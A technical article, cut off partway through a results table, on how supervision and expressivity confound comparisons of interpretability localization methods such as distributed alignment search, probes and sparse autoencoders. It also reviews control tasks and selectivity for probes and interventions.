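# Controlling for supervision and expressivity when comparing interpretability localization methods

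## Localization methods and what each is given to work with

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces activations, which in a language model are long vectors of numbers, one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these activations to explain what a network does. Much of this work is localization, which means finding where in the activations a network stores information that it later uses. Researchers who know the location can test a hypothesis about how the network reaches its answers, and can sometimes change its behaviour by editing a few numbers.

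Several benchmarks now rank localization methods, but these methods differ widely in the data they use and the number of parameters they fit. Some use only a collection of activations. Others use thousands of examples labeled with the desired answer and adjust tens of thousands of parameters until the network produces that answer. We therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether a method ranks higher because it gives a better account of the network or because it has a stronger fitting procedure.

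### Swapping a variable between two sentences

"The author near the senators" takes the verb "is", and "The authors near the senators" takes "are". To get both right, a language model has to match the verb to the subject rather than to "senators", the noun closest to the verb. It might use a simple algorithm that determines whether the subject is plural, stores the result, and chooses the verb accordingly. In that case, whether the subject is plural is a causal variable, meaning a quantity in a hypothesised algorithm that the network may compute and use. Correct verbs do not show that the network has such a variable, since a different process could produce the same verbs.

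The example comes from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. Each task consists of sentence pairs that differ in only one feature, which here is the number of the subject. The distracting noun is the same in both sentences.

An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis directly. The experimenter picks a site in the network, such as the activation at a certain layer above the last token. The network first runs on the source input, "The authors near the senators", and the experimenter records the activation at that site. The network then runs on the base input, "The author near the senators", but the experimenter overwrites part of the activation at the site with the recorded values before the remaining layers run. If the overwritten part encodes the number of the subject, and later layers get the number from there, the network should now continue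 with "are", even though the subject of the base input is singular. Some papers call the operation activation patching and the source a counterfactual input.

In this example the predicted verb is also the verb that the source sentence would have produced. The test is therefore lenient, because copying the whole activation at the end of the network gives "are" no matter how the network stores number. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a stricter test using two-digit addition, with 17 + 25 as the base, 30 + 47 as the source, and the carried one as the causal variable. Only the base has a carry, and removing it changes the answer from 42 to 32, which is also different from the source's answer of 77. A swap that yields 32 has therefore changed the carry without changing the digits.

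A base and source pair, together with the output that should follow the intervention, is a labelled counterfactual. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the output of the hypothesised algorithm after the same swap:

IIA = (pairs on which the two outputs agree) / (all pairs)

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, treat IIA as a graded measure of how well the algorithm summarises the network, with 100% as a perfect match. But when only two outputs are possible, a useless swap can still agree with the algorithm about half the time. IIA also depends on the choice of pairs. Mueller and colleagues drop every pair on which the network answers wrongly before any intervention, so their IIA describes only the cases in which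 the network succeeds. Arora and colleagues instead use a log odds-ratio, which measures how far the swap shifts probability from the base's verb towards the source's verb and registers shifts too small to change the most likely word.

### Swapping a subspace

An activation usually encodes many things at once, so the experimenter wants to copy only the part that encodes the variable. The obvious parts to copy are individual entries of the vector, which researchers call neurons, but a network need not encode each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues show the problem this causes in a network small enough to check by hand.

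Their network computes logical AND for two binary inputs. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, which gives two neurons, and outputs "true" when the sum of the neurons exceeds 1.8. The base (0, 1) produces the activation (-0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1) produces (0.60, 1.28). If the causal variable is the first input, taking its value from the source should change the base to (1, 1), so the network should output "true". Swapping only the first neuron gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network still outputs "false". The first input is encoded along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which isn't aligned with either neuron. Swapping along that direction gives the activation (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

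The general operation replaces the component of the base activation that lies in a chosen subspace:

h_new = P h_source + (I - P) h_base

Here h_source and h_base are the two activations at the chosen site, each a vector of length d. P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace, and I is the identity matrix. The first term takes from the source whatever lies inside the subspace, and the second keeps from the base whatever lies outside it. If the rows of a matrix R are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then P = RᵀR, and the formula rearranges to

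h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source - R h_base)

With a single direction, a unit vector a, this becomes h_base + (a·h_source - a·h_base) a. Arora and colleagues use this one-dimensional form for every method they compare because they reason that a feature with two values, such as singular and plural, should need only one direction if the network encodes it linearly.

### The methods in the comparison

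Given a site, most localization methods are ways of choosing P. The simplest choice is P = I, a full-vector swap. It is a natural baseline because it copies the entire activation and needs no fitting, but it cannot separate variables at the same site.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using labels. *CausalGym* uses the first component as the direction a, in the hope that sentences which differ systematically in number will vary mostly in number. K-means clustering also uses no labels. It sorts the activations into two compact clusters and takes the direction from one centre to the other.

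Difference-in-means uses labels to separate singular subjects from plural ones. Its direction is the average activation over the singular subjects minus the average over the plural ones, which requires no optimisation.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the label from the activation h. It fits a weight vector a and a constant b so that a·h + b separates singular from plural, and the weight vector also serves as the direction for the swap. When a variable has more than two values, the probe has several weight vectors, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the subspace they span. A probe can read a variable accurately even if the network doesn't use it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) repeats an old warning that a probe may learn the task itself and reveal little about the representation. Swapping along the probe's direction at least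 tests for an effect on the output.

A learned mask over neurons takes a different approach, because its training involves the network's output. Each neuron i receives an adjustable number m_i, which a sigmoid function turns into a weight between 0 and 1. During training the new value of the neuron is a blend:

new value = (1 - weight) × base value + weight × source value

Gradient descent adjusts the numbers so that the network, after the blended swap, gives the output that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. A temperature setting falls during training and pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1, so the final mask specifies which neurons to copy. In *RAVEL*, a benchmark on attributes of cities, people and objects, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) add a penalty that favours small masks. Mueller and colleagues use no such penalty. Either way, the mask can select only whole neurons. *Bucketing the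 Good Apples* (2026) observes that neuron-level interventions in general assume that the variable sits in a particular set of neurons. This assumption is false for the AND network above.

A mask can also operate on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns a large dictionary of features from unlabelled activations by reconstructing each activation from a few active features at a time. Huang and colleagues trained one on 4,096-dimensional activations of the language model Llama2-7B, with 16,384 features and 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. Reconstruction is never exact, so Mueller and colleagues keep the base's reconstruction error when they swap features. With the error kept, a swap amounts to

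h_new = h_base + D(m ∘ (f_source - f_base))

where f_source and f_base are the feature values, m is the mask, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and D is the matrix that maps features back to activations. This moves the base activation along dictionary directions that the SAE fixed earlier, without any knowledge of the variable.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the subspace itself. The experimenter chooses the number of dimensions k, and R starts as k random perpendicular directions. In each training step the network runs on a batch of base inputs with the current subspace swapped in from the sources. The procedure compares the resulting outputs with the predicted ones, traces the error back through the frozen later layers, and adjusts R while keeping its rows perpendicular and of unit length. In symbols, DAS looks for the R that minimises

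sum over labelled counterfactuals of -log p(predicted output | base input, swap along R)

DAS leaves the network's weights fixed and fits only the alignment map, a function that re-describes the activation so that one part of the description stands for the variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that swapping individual neurons is, in many cases, DAS with the identity as the alignment map. The map can also be non-linear, provided it is invertible and differentiable, but researchers normally use a rotation.

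In the first experiment with DAS, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. They hypothesised two variables, one for the equality of each pair. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached an IIA of 60% at best. DAS reached 100%, measured on the pairs used for training.

DAS leaves the choice of k to trial and error, a chore that *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still lists among its requirements. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed the chore with Boundless DAS. This version learns a complete rotation of the activation and, along with it, the boundaries of the block of rotated coordinates to swap. Coordinate i receives the weight

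sigmoid((i - b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ - i)/β)

where b₁ and b₂ are the boundaries and β is a temperature. As β shrinks, the weight approaches 1 between the boundaries and 0 elsewhere. For an activation of 1,024 dimensions, an exhaustive search with ordinary DAS would mean 1,024 separate fits, and Boundless DAS needs one.

### Labels, objectives and parameters

The table lists what each method is given for a 4,096-dimensional activation, the size in Llama2-7B and in Alpaca, the model Wu and colleagues studied. The SAE row is based on the 16,384-feature dictionary of Huang and colleagues.

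| Method | Labels used in fitting | Does the objective include the network's outputs? | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector swap | None | No | 0 |
| PCA, first component | None | No | 4,095 |
| k-means, two clusters | None | No | 4,095 |
| Difference-in-means | Class of each input | No | 4,095 |
| Linear probe, two classes | Class of each input | No | 4,097 |
| Mask over neurons | Labelled counterfactuals | Yes | 4,096 |
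| Mask over SAE features | None for the dictionary; labelled counterfactuals for the mask | For the mask only | 16,384 in the mask; about 134 million in the dictionary |
| DAS, 16 dimensions | Labelled counterfactuals | Yes | 65,280 |
| Boundless DAS | Labelled counterfactuals | Yes | About 16.8 million matrix entries, plus the boundaries |

A single direction has 4,096 entries but only 4,095 degrees of freedom, because its length doesn't affect the swap. The probe has 4,096 weights and a constant. DAS with 16 dimensions has 16 × (4,096 - 16) = 65,280 degrees of freedom. Its 16 vectors have 65,536 entries in total, but there are 256 fewer degrees of freedom because the vectors must be perpendicular and of unit length, and because rotating them within their subspace doesn't change the swap.

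The degrees of freedom in DAS increase quickly with k. Mueller and colleagues use 16 dimensions for the carry in addition and for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For the answer token, they use half of all dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that gives 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, degrees of freedom. Two rows labelled "DAS", even in the same results table, can therefore represent fits with very different degrees of freedom.

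The figure for Boundless DAS counts the entries in the rotation matrix, 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, which overstates the method's degrees of freedom. A rotation of that size has about 8.4 million. The final swap depends only on which subspace the rotation and the boundaries select, so for a single variable the effective number is at most 4.2 million, still about a thousand times as many as the neuron mask has.

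Benchmarks also commonly use labels to choose the layer and token position, by picking those that score best. The table leaves this out. Arora and colleagues take the best-scoring position in each layer. Mueller and colleagues do the same for most tasks, and report both the best layer and the average over layers. Even a full-vector swap, which has no parameters, benefits from labels in this way.

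The word "unsupervised" is also a poor guide to the supervision a method uses. PCA and SAEs produce their features without labels, but on the larger benchmarks a second step uses labels to select the features that represent the variable. Mueller and colleagues train a mask on labelled counterfactuals. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier on the attribute's values and keep the features to which it gives enough weight, yet their results table lists the supervision of PCA and SAEs as "None". *From Directions to Regions* (2026) proposes another unsupervised way to decompose activations and reports that it beats supervised methods at localization. When the benchmark scores this method, it also applies a learned mask to the features. The result may well reflect better features, but it does not show that localization can work without counterfactual labels.

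### Supervision and expressivity

The table's columns mix two separate properties, supervision and expressivity. Supervision is all the information about the variable that a method receives: labels, input pairs, target outputs, and any labels that guide selection or tuning. Expressivity is the range of input-output behaviour that a method can produce by fitting, regardless of what the network has learned.

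Supervision and expressivity can vary independently. A neuron mask and DAS can train on the same labelled counterfactuals, but the mask can only select neurons, while DAS can choose a subspace in any orientation. A gap between them on equal data reflects this extra freedom, but it doesn't show whether DAS used the freedom to find the variable or to force the output. A linear probe and one-dimensional DAS are equally expressive, since both choose a single direction from the same set, but they are trained for different goals. The probe's direction must separate the classes, while the DAS direction must make the network produce a given word.

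That difference also affects expressivity, so a parameter count measures expressivity only roughly. The SAE dictionary has more parameters than anything else in the table, but its training uses neither the variable nor the output, so only the mask can be fitted to a desired answer. A DAS direction has only about four thousand degrees of freedom, but gradient descent can use all of them to raise the probability of the target word. In *CausalGym*, that was enough to produce a sizeable effect even for arbitrary target words.

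*ReFT* (2024), a related technique, shows that an edit confined to a small subspace can do much more than reveal what was already in the model once the edit is trained on outputs. It starts from the swap formula above and replaces the source component, R h_source, with a learned linear function of the base activation. The edit therefore copies nothing from a second input, and training it adapts the model to new tasks while the model's own weights stay frozen. On commonsense reasoning, ReFT outperformed LoRA, a standard parameter-efficient method for adapting language models, with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters. DAS is more constrained because it can only insert values that the network computes on some source input, so ReFT's results are limited evidence of what DAS can do.

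The amount of training data also matters. Mueller and colleagues trained on about 300 examples for the multiple-choice task. At that size, a 16-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional activation has more than 200 degrees of freedom per example. This ratio makes a good fit to the training pairs weak evidence by itself, but it does not prove overfitting, because the frozen network restricts how any subspace can affect the output.

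### Why a ranking is hard to read

In *RAVEL*, Huang and colleagues tested whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of a city, while leaving its other attributes alone. Their score averages the success rates for changing the target attribute and preserving the others. On entities absent from the training set, the methods listed as unsupervised scored between 39.5% and 48.6%. A probe-based method trained on attribute labels scored 48.8%. The neuron mask, trained on counterfactual outputs, scored 52.2% and DAS 56.5%. A version of DAS with an added objective to leave the other attributes unchanged scored 60.1%. The scores rise with the amount of supervision, and Huang and colleagues write that "more supervision results in higher performance."

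At least two explanations fit this order. The network may store each attribute in a subspace at an angle to its neurons, which only a search with a clear target finds. PCA is given no information about which attribute is being studied, here continent, so its low score may reflect missing information more than bad features. Alternatively, the methods trained on outputs may do better because the score measures exactly what they optimise, and they would find some subspace that changes the output whether or not the network stores the attribute there. Testing on new entities provides evidence against mere memorisation of the training cities, but the methods could still have found a subspace that controls the output for new cities too without storing the attribute. The same two explanations could account for the results in *MIB*, where DAS also comes first overall. Mueller and colleagues present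 its DAS scores as a ceiling against which to judge unsupervised features.

Expressive methods can still fail, and their failures can be informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied Boundless DAS to the carry in four-digit addition, in two checkpoints of a language model from different stages of its training. The fitted swaps produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems, and on 3.1% and 9.4% of the tuning problems. Because the method has millions of adjustable parameters, its failure to move the carry is more informative than a success would have been. The failure makes a simple linear encoding at that site look less likely, although a failed optimisation could give the same result.

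Most papers report successful localizations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that applications of DAS treat a well-fitting alignment map as sufficient evidence that the network implements the hypothesised algorithm. Whether that inference holds depends on how well the map would have fitted if the network did not implement the algorithm, and researchers use several controls to test this.

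Control tasks replace the real labels or target outputs with arbitrary ones, so any score a method still achieves must come from fitting. Baselines on untrained networks show how high the score goes when the network has learned nothing about the task, and baselines on random directions show how high it goes when nobody has searched for the direction. Limits on the fitted map, such as fewer dimensions or a simpler class of functions, reduce what a method can achieve through fitting alone. Matched supervision gives the competing methods the same labels, input pairs and tuning effort. Held-out tests score a fitted swap on words, sentence templates or entities that were not used to fit it.

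## Control tasks for probes

Researchers using probes faced the question early of how much of a probe's score comes from fitting it. By 2019 they had trained probes to read parts of speech, syntax and other properties from language models' activations, often with high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, doubted that this accuracy showed what the models had learned. Most English words have the same part of speech almost every time they occur. If a probe can recognise the word from its activation, it can learn a tag for each word from the training labels and score well, even when the network does not represent the difference between nouns and verbs.

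### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how far a probe can get by this kind of memorisation. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

1. List the word types in the corpus, meaning the distinct words as opposed to their individual occurrences.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, using the frequencies of the tags in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
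4. Train a new probe of the same architecture on the same activations to predict the random tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task

Suppose there are only three tags, each equally likely to be drawn, and two training sentences, "The dogs run" and "The run ended". The last column shows the labels from one possible draw.

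| Word | Real tag in "The dogs run" | Real tag in "The run ended" | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | | determiner |
| run | verb | noun | noun |
| ended | | verb | noun |

The real part-of-speech tag of "run" depends on the sentence, but its control label is always the same. If the control label for "dogs" is "determiner", that label is unrelated to the word's grammar, so a probe can learn it only by recovering the word from the activation and memorizing its label.

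Suppose a probe tags all three words of the test sentence "The cats run" correctly on the real task, and "cats" did not appear in the training data. If the same architecture can memorise every training word, it gets "the" and "run" right on the control task and has a one-in-three chance on "cats". Its expected control accuracy is (1 + 1 + 1/3)/3, or about 78%, so its selectivity is 22 points. An architecture that cannot memorise at all would guess every control label, so its expected control accuracy would be about 33% and its selectivity 67 points. Both are perfect on the real task, but memorisation could account for part of the first one's accuracy.

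Hewitt and Liang built a second control for dependency edge prediction, where the probe predicts each word's parent in the sentence's syntax tree. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

### Which probes were selective

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first recurrent layer of ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers above a layer of context-free word embeddings. The training data was 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus. They compared linear probes with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For dependency edges, the simplest probe was bilinear, scoring a pair of words by combining their activations through a learned matrix.

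The table gives accuracies in percent and selectivities in percentage points. The last two columns show selectivity with dropout, which here randomly zeroes 40% of the values during training, and with settings that Hewitt and Liang chose by hand to make the probes selective.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | With dropout | Hand-picked settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
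| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | -0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

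On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP with one hidden layer beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real task could easily come from a greater capacity to memorise. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, reaching 71.2% accuracy on the random tags. The results for dependency edges are less clear-cut, because the MLPs were 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear function may be unable to extract some information about syntax trees.

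Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, lowered the selectivity of three of the four MLPs in the table, though it helped the bilinear probe considerably. A likely reason it did poorly with MLPs is that regularisers usually aim to close the gap between training and test accuracy, and memorising individual words creates little gap because most test words also occur in training.

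Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked better. The smaller MLP still reached 97.2% on parts of speech, while control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked at the right strength, especially for dependency edges. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech but helped the dependency MLPs. None of these methods worked over a broad range of settings, so an MLP with sensible-looking default settings can still memorise well.

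### Comparing layers

Localization often involves comparing layers, and measuring selectivity complicated one accepted comparison. Several studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the word embeddings, which may make words easier to identify there and account for the extra accuracy. The pattern was weaker for dependency edges. The MLP was more selective on the second layer, but the bilinear probe had nearly equal selectivity on both (6.7 and 6.2 points).

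Selectivity does not settle which layer represents parts of speech better, because it falls whenever word identity becomes easier to read, even if the grammatical information stays the same. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore tried a more direct comparison. They gave the probe the context-free word embedding B along with the layer's activation R, and subtracted the score of a probe that received B and a vector of zeros:

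score(B and R) - score(B and zeros)

The difference measures only what a layer adds to the word itself. On coarse part-of-speech tags, simply subtracting the score of a probe on B from the score of a probe on R put the first layer ahead by 0.20 bits to 0.16. The conditional method also put it ahead, by 0.22 to 0.20, but the gap was half as large. Selectivity had pointed to a real confound, but ranking the layers by selectivity would have put them in the wrong order by this measure.

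### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too powerful. For them, probing means estimating mutual information, the amount by which the activation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's expected loss on new data, its cross-entropy, bounds it from above:

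cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL

The KL term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. H(T) minus a probe's cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. On this account, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the tag or the probe has learned the task, because no probe can extract information that the activations lack.

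Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task itself. A lookup table with a default guess for unknown words solves it optimally, and the task removes ambiguity by giving a word like "love" the same label as a noun and as a verb. They see no reason to penalise memorisation either, because people learn much of their language by memorising words.

The bound is correct, but mutual information is poorly suited to localization. If every sentence produces different activations, as Pimentel and colleagues assume of the language model BERT, the activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. This is true of any layer that keeps sentences distinct, so all such layers have the same mutual information with syntax. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version. They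 conclude that probing should measure the information that a chosen family of functions, such as linear ones, can extract. Pimentel and colleagues concede that networks may make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of ease. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes one candidate, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels.

Their objection still partly applies to careless readings of selectivity. A control accuracy of 92.8% shows that a probe can memorise labels for words, but not that it reached its 97.3% on the real tags by memorising.

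Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction with the same mathematics. They rewrite the loss as

cross-entropy = H(T) - I(T; R) + KL

and argue that it can be low either because the activations are informative or because KL is small, which they interpret as the probe learning the task. This answers less than it seems to. A smaller KL brings the loss closer to the true uncertainty but never below it, so a better fit still cannot overstate the mutual information.

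Their second claim concerns control functions, the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues propose. A control function keeps the real labels but replaces each activation with something simpler, such as a vector that depends only on the word. The resulting drop in mutual information, called the gain, measures what context contributes. For part-of-speech tags in eleven languages, Pimentel and colleagues estimated a positive gain for BERT over fastText word vectors in only five. The largest was 8.8% of the tag entropy, in Korean. The estimates for the other six were slightly negative, although the true gain cannot be. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of fitting probes with finite data, so the ease of fitting affects their measure as well.

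Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent, with errors that differ only by constants. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. This assumption fails for Hewitt and Liang's original control task, because its labels depend on the word, which the activations usually reveal. The experiments also give only weak support for equivalence. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria ranged from 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. With correlations this low, the two criteria will often favour different probes. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless call the agreement high, because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate no better, at 0.06 to 0.18.

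### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested that assumption with a method that has no separate classifier. They placed 200 learned vectors in front of the input to GPT-2, kept the model's weights frozen, and read the label from its next-token prediction. They then measured accuracy on the real and control tasks for both the pretrained model and a copy with random weights.

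| Method | Pretrained, real tags | Pretrained, control | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, which makes it the least selective of the three probes. On the randomly initialised model it had the lowest accuracy, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. Prompting therefore seems to fit too much by itself when judged by the control task, but almost nothing when judged by the random network. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

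Hewitt and Liang's results support the conclusion that control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Their linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task from ELMo's first recurrent layer and 65.2% from the second. Fitting only has to supply the arbitrary link between a word and its label. The network supplies the word identity and, with prompting, also the computation that turns the learned vectors into an answer. Selectivity, which is linguistic-task accuracy minus control-task accuracy, is safest for comparing probes on the same activations. Between layers or networks, a change in either accuracy can change selectivity.

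*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used word-type controls to follow twelve properties through the training of the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Selectivity stayed negative for the length of a word's dependency arc and for its depth in the syntax tree. Both properties depend on the sentence, while the control label depends only on the word, so the random task can be easier. For some regression tasks on word sequences, selectivity rose above 1. Because the score for these tasks, R², cannot exceed 1, this can happen only if the control probe does worse than a constant guess. A control probe has no basis for predicting the label of a test sequence that never occurred in its training data.

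### Controls for other shortcuts

Word identity is only one of many shortcuts a probe can use. Suppose a probe detects from an activation that the previous word was "the" and therefore predicts a noun. This rule helps predict real tags but not random ones, so it increases selectivity even if the network has no representation of nouns. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is unclear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences.

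Many later papers have shuffled the labels instead. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models distinguished three classes of evidence with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91, and shuffling the labels reduced the average to 0.332, about chance. But shuffling removes the consistency that made Hewitt and Liang's labels learnable. A probe could memorise every shuffled training label and still score at chance on new examples, so a chance score does not show that the probe's expressivity is limited. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) makes this point about its own random-label control, and restricts the probes to linear functions instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts control-task baselines first in its list of standards for probing, but describes the control only as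 random labels assigned to inputs, so a researcher who followed that description could easily run the weaker shuffling test.

A better adaptation targets a shortcut that is plausible in the given experiment. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels along with a separate classifier that receives only short character sequences from the text, to check whether surface wording predicts the label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses probes to track a state that changes along a sequence. Its control swaps whole label sequences between inputs, which preserves the mix of labels at each position, so a probe could still use position to predict the label. The control probes did no better than a guess based on position alone, while most of the real probes were almost perfect.

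In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) let a model reason step by step, copied one activation at a time from the reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied activation. Position was a possible confound because activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones. The probe could therefore score well by inferring an activation's position and predicting the success rate there.

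They built two controls for this confound. The origin control gives all activations at the same position one fixed random label, while preserving the overall success rate. It applies Hewitt and Liang's design to positions instead of words, and measures how well a probe can identify positions and memorise their labels. The within-position control shuffles the real outcomes among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so this control measures how well a probe can predict outcomes from that rate alone.

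Mehrafarin and Konstas scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, for which chance is 0.5. Over 25 reasoning tasks, the probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 0.836, against 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the corresponding averages were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for every task on both models, but on Causal Judgement the Qwen probe was close to chance and its selectivity was only 0.042.

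These results make position an unlikely explanation for most of the probes' success, but they leave other explanations open. A probe that recognised easy questions would beat both controls, because neither preserves the link between a question and its success rate. A probe that recognised particular words in the reasoning would also beat them, and this is the shortcut Hewitt and Liang's original labels would test. Each control task measures only the shortcut that its labels preserve, so researchers have to suspect a shortcut before they can control for it.

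These controls also don't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which a property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations. Interchange interventions do test whether the network uses the information, and a control for them has to randomise the output tokens that the method is trained to produce.

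## Control tasks for interventions

An interchange intervention affects the network's next word, so its control task must make the next word arbitrary. Arora and colleagues built such a control into *CausalGym*. Distributed alignment search (DAS) had by far the largest effects in the benchmark, but after they subtracted its effect on the control task, it scored lower than a linear probe on six of the nine models.

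### The tasks and the effect measure

Most of the 29 tasks come from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of English sentences for testing language models on grammar. Four tasks concern agreement, seven licensing (the word "any", for example, needs an earlier negation), six garden-path sentences, four subordinate clauses, and eight long-distance dependencies. For each task, Arora and colleagues sampled 200 training pairs and added a copy of each with base and source swapped, for a total of 400. They made 100 test pairs in the same way from 50 new pairs, and no test sentence occurs in the training set. The networks are nine Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order.

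Each method supplies a single direction for the swap, and the effect of the swap is its log odds-ratio:

log odds-ratio = log [ p(y_b) / p(y_s) × p*(y_s) / p*(y_b) ]

Here y_b is the word that fits the base sentence, and y_s is the word that fits the source. The network gives a word probability p when it runs normally on the base, and p* when it runs on the base with the swap. Suppose "is" has a probability of 60% and "are" 10% before the swap, and 20% and 40% after it. The ratio is 6 × 2 = 12, and its natural logarithm is 2.48. A swap that has no effect scores 0, and the score has no upper limit.

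Arora and colleagues ran the swap after every layer, at the last token of each region of the sentence template, such as the subject or the prepositional phrase. They took the largest average effect of any region in each layer, then averaged these values over layers.

### Replacing the answers with " dog" and " give"

The control task keeps the sentences and the two classes but changes the words that the swap should produce. In the gender task, the correct word is "he" for a sentence about John and "she" for one about Jane. The control replaces "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". Nothing in English links a name's gender to these words, so the network should have no mechanism for choosing between them by gender. Wu and colleagues had earlier tried this design on an untrained LLaMA.

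DAS trains on the target words, so it searches for a new direction for the control task. The probe, difference-in-means, PCA and k-means use only activations and classes, which the control doesn't change, so they return the same direction. Their control score measures how far the direction for the real variable happens to shift the model's output between " dog" and " give".

Selectivity is again the score on the real task minus the score on the control. The table shows averages over the 29 tasks. It includes the full-vector swap, which Arora and colleagues report in their task-by-task results.

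| Model | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | Difference-in-means, effect | Full swap, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity | Difference-in-means, selectivity | Full swap, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
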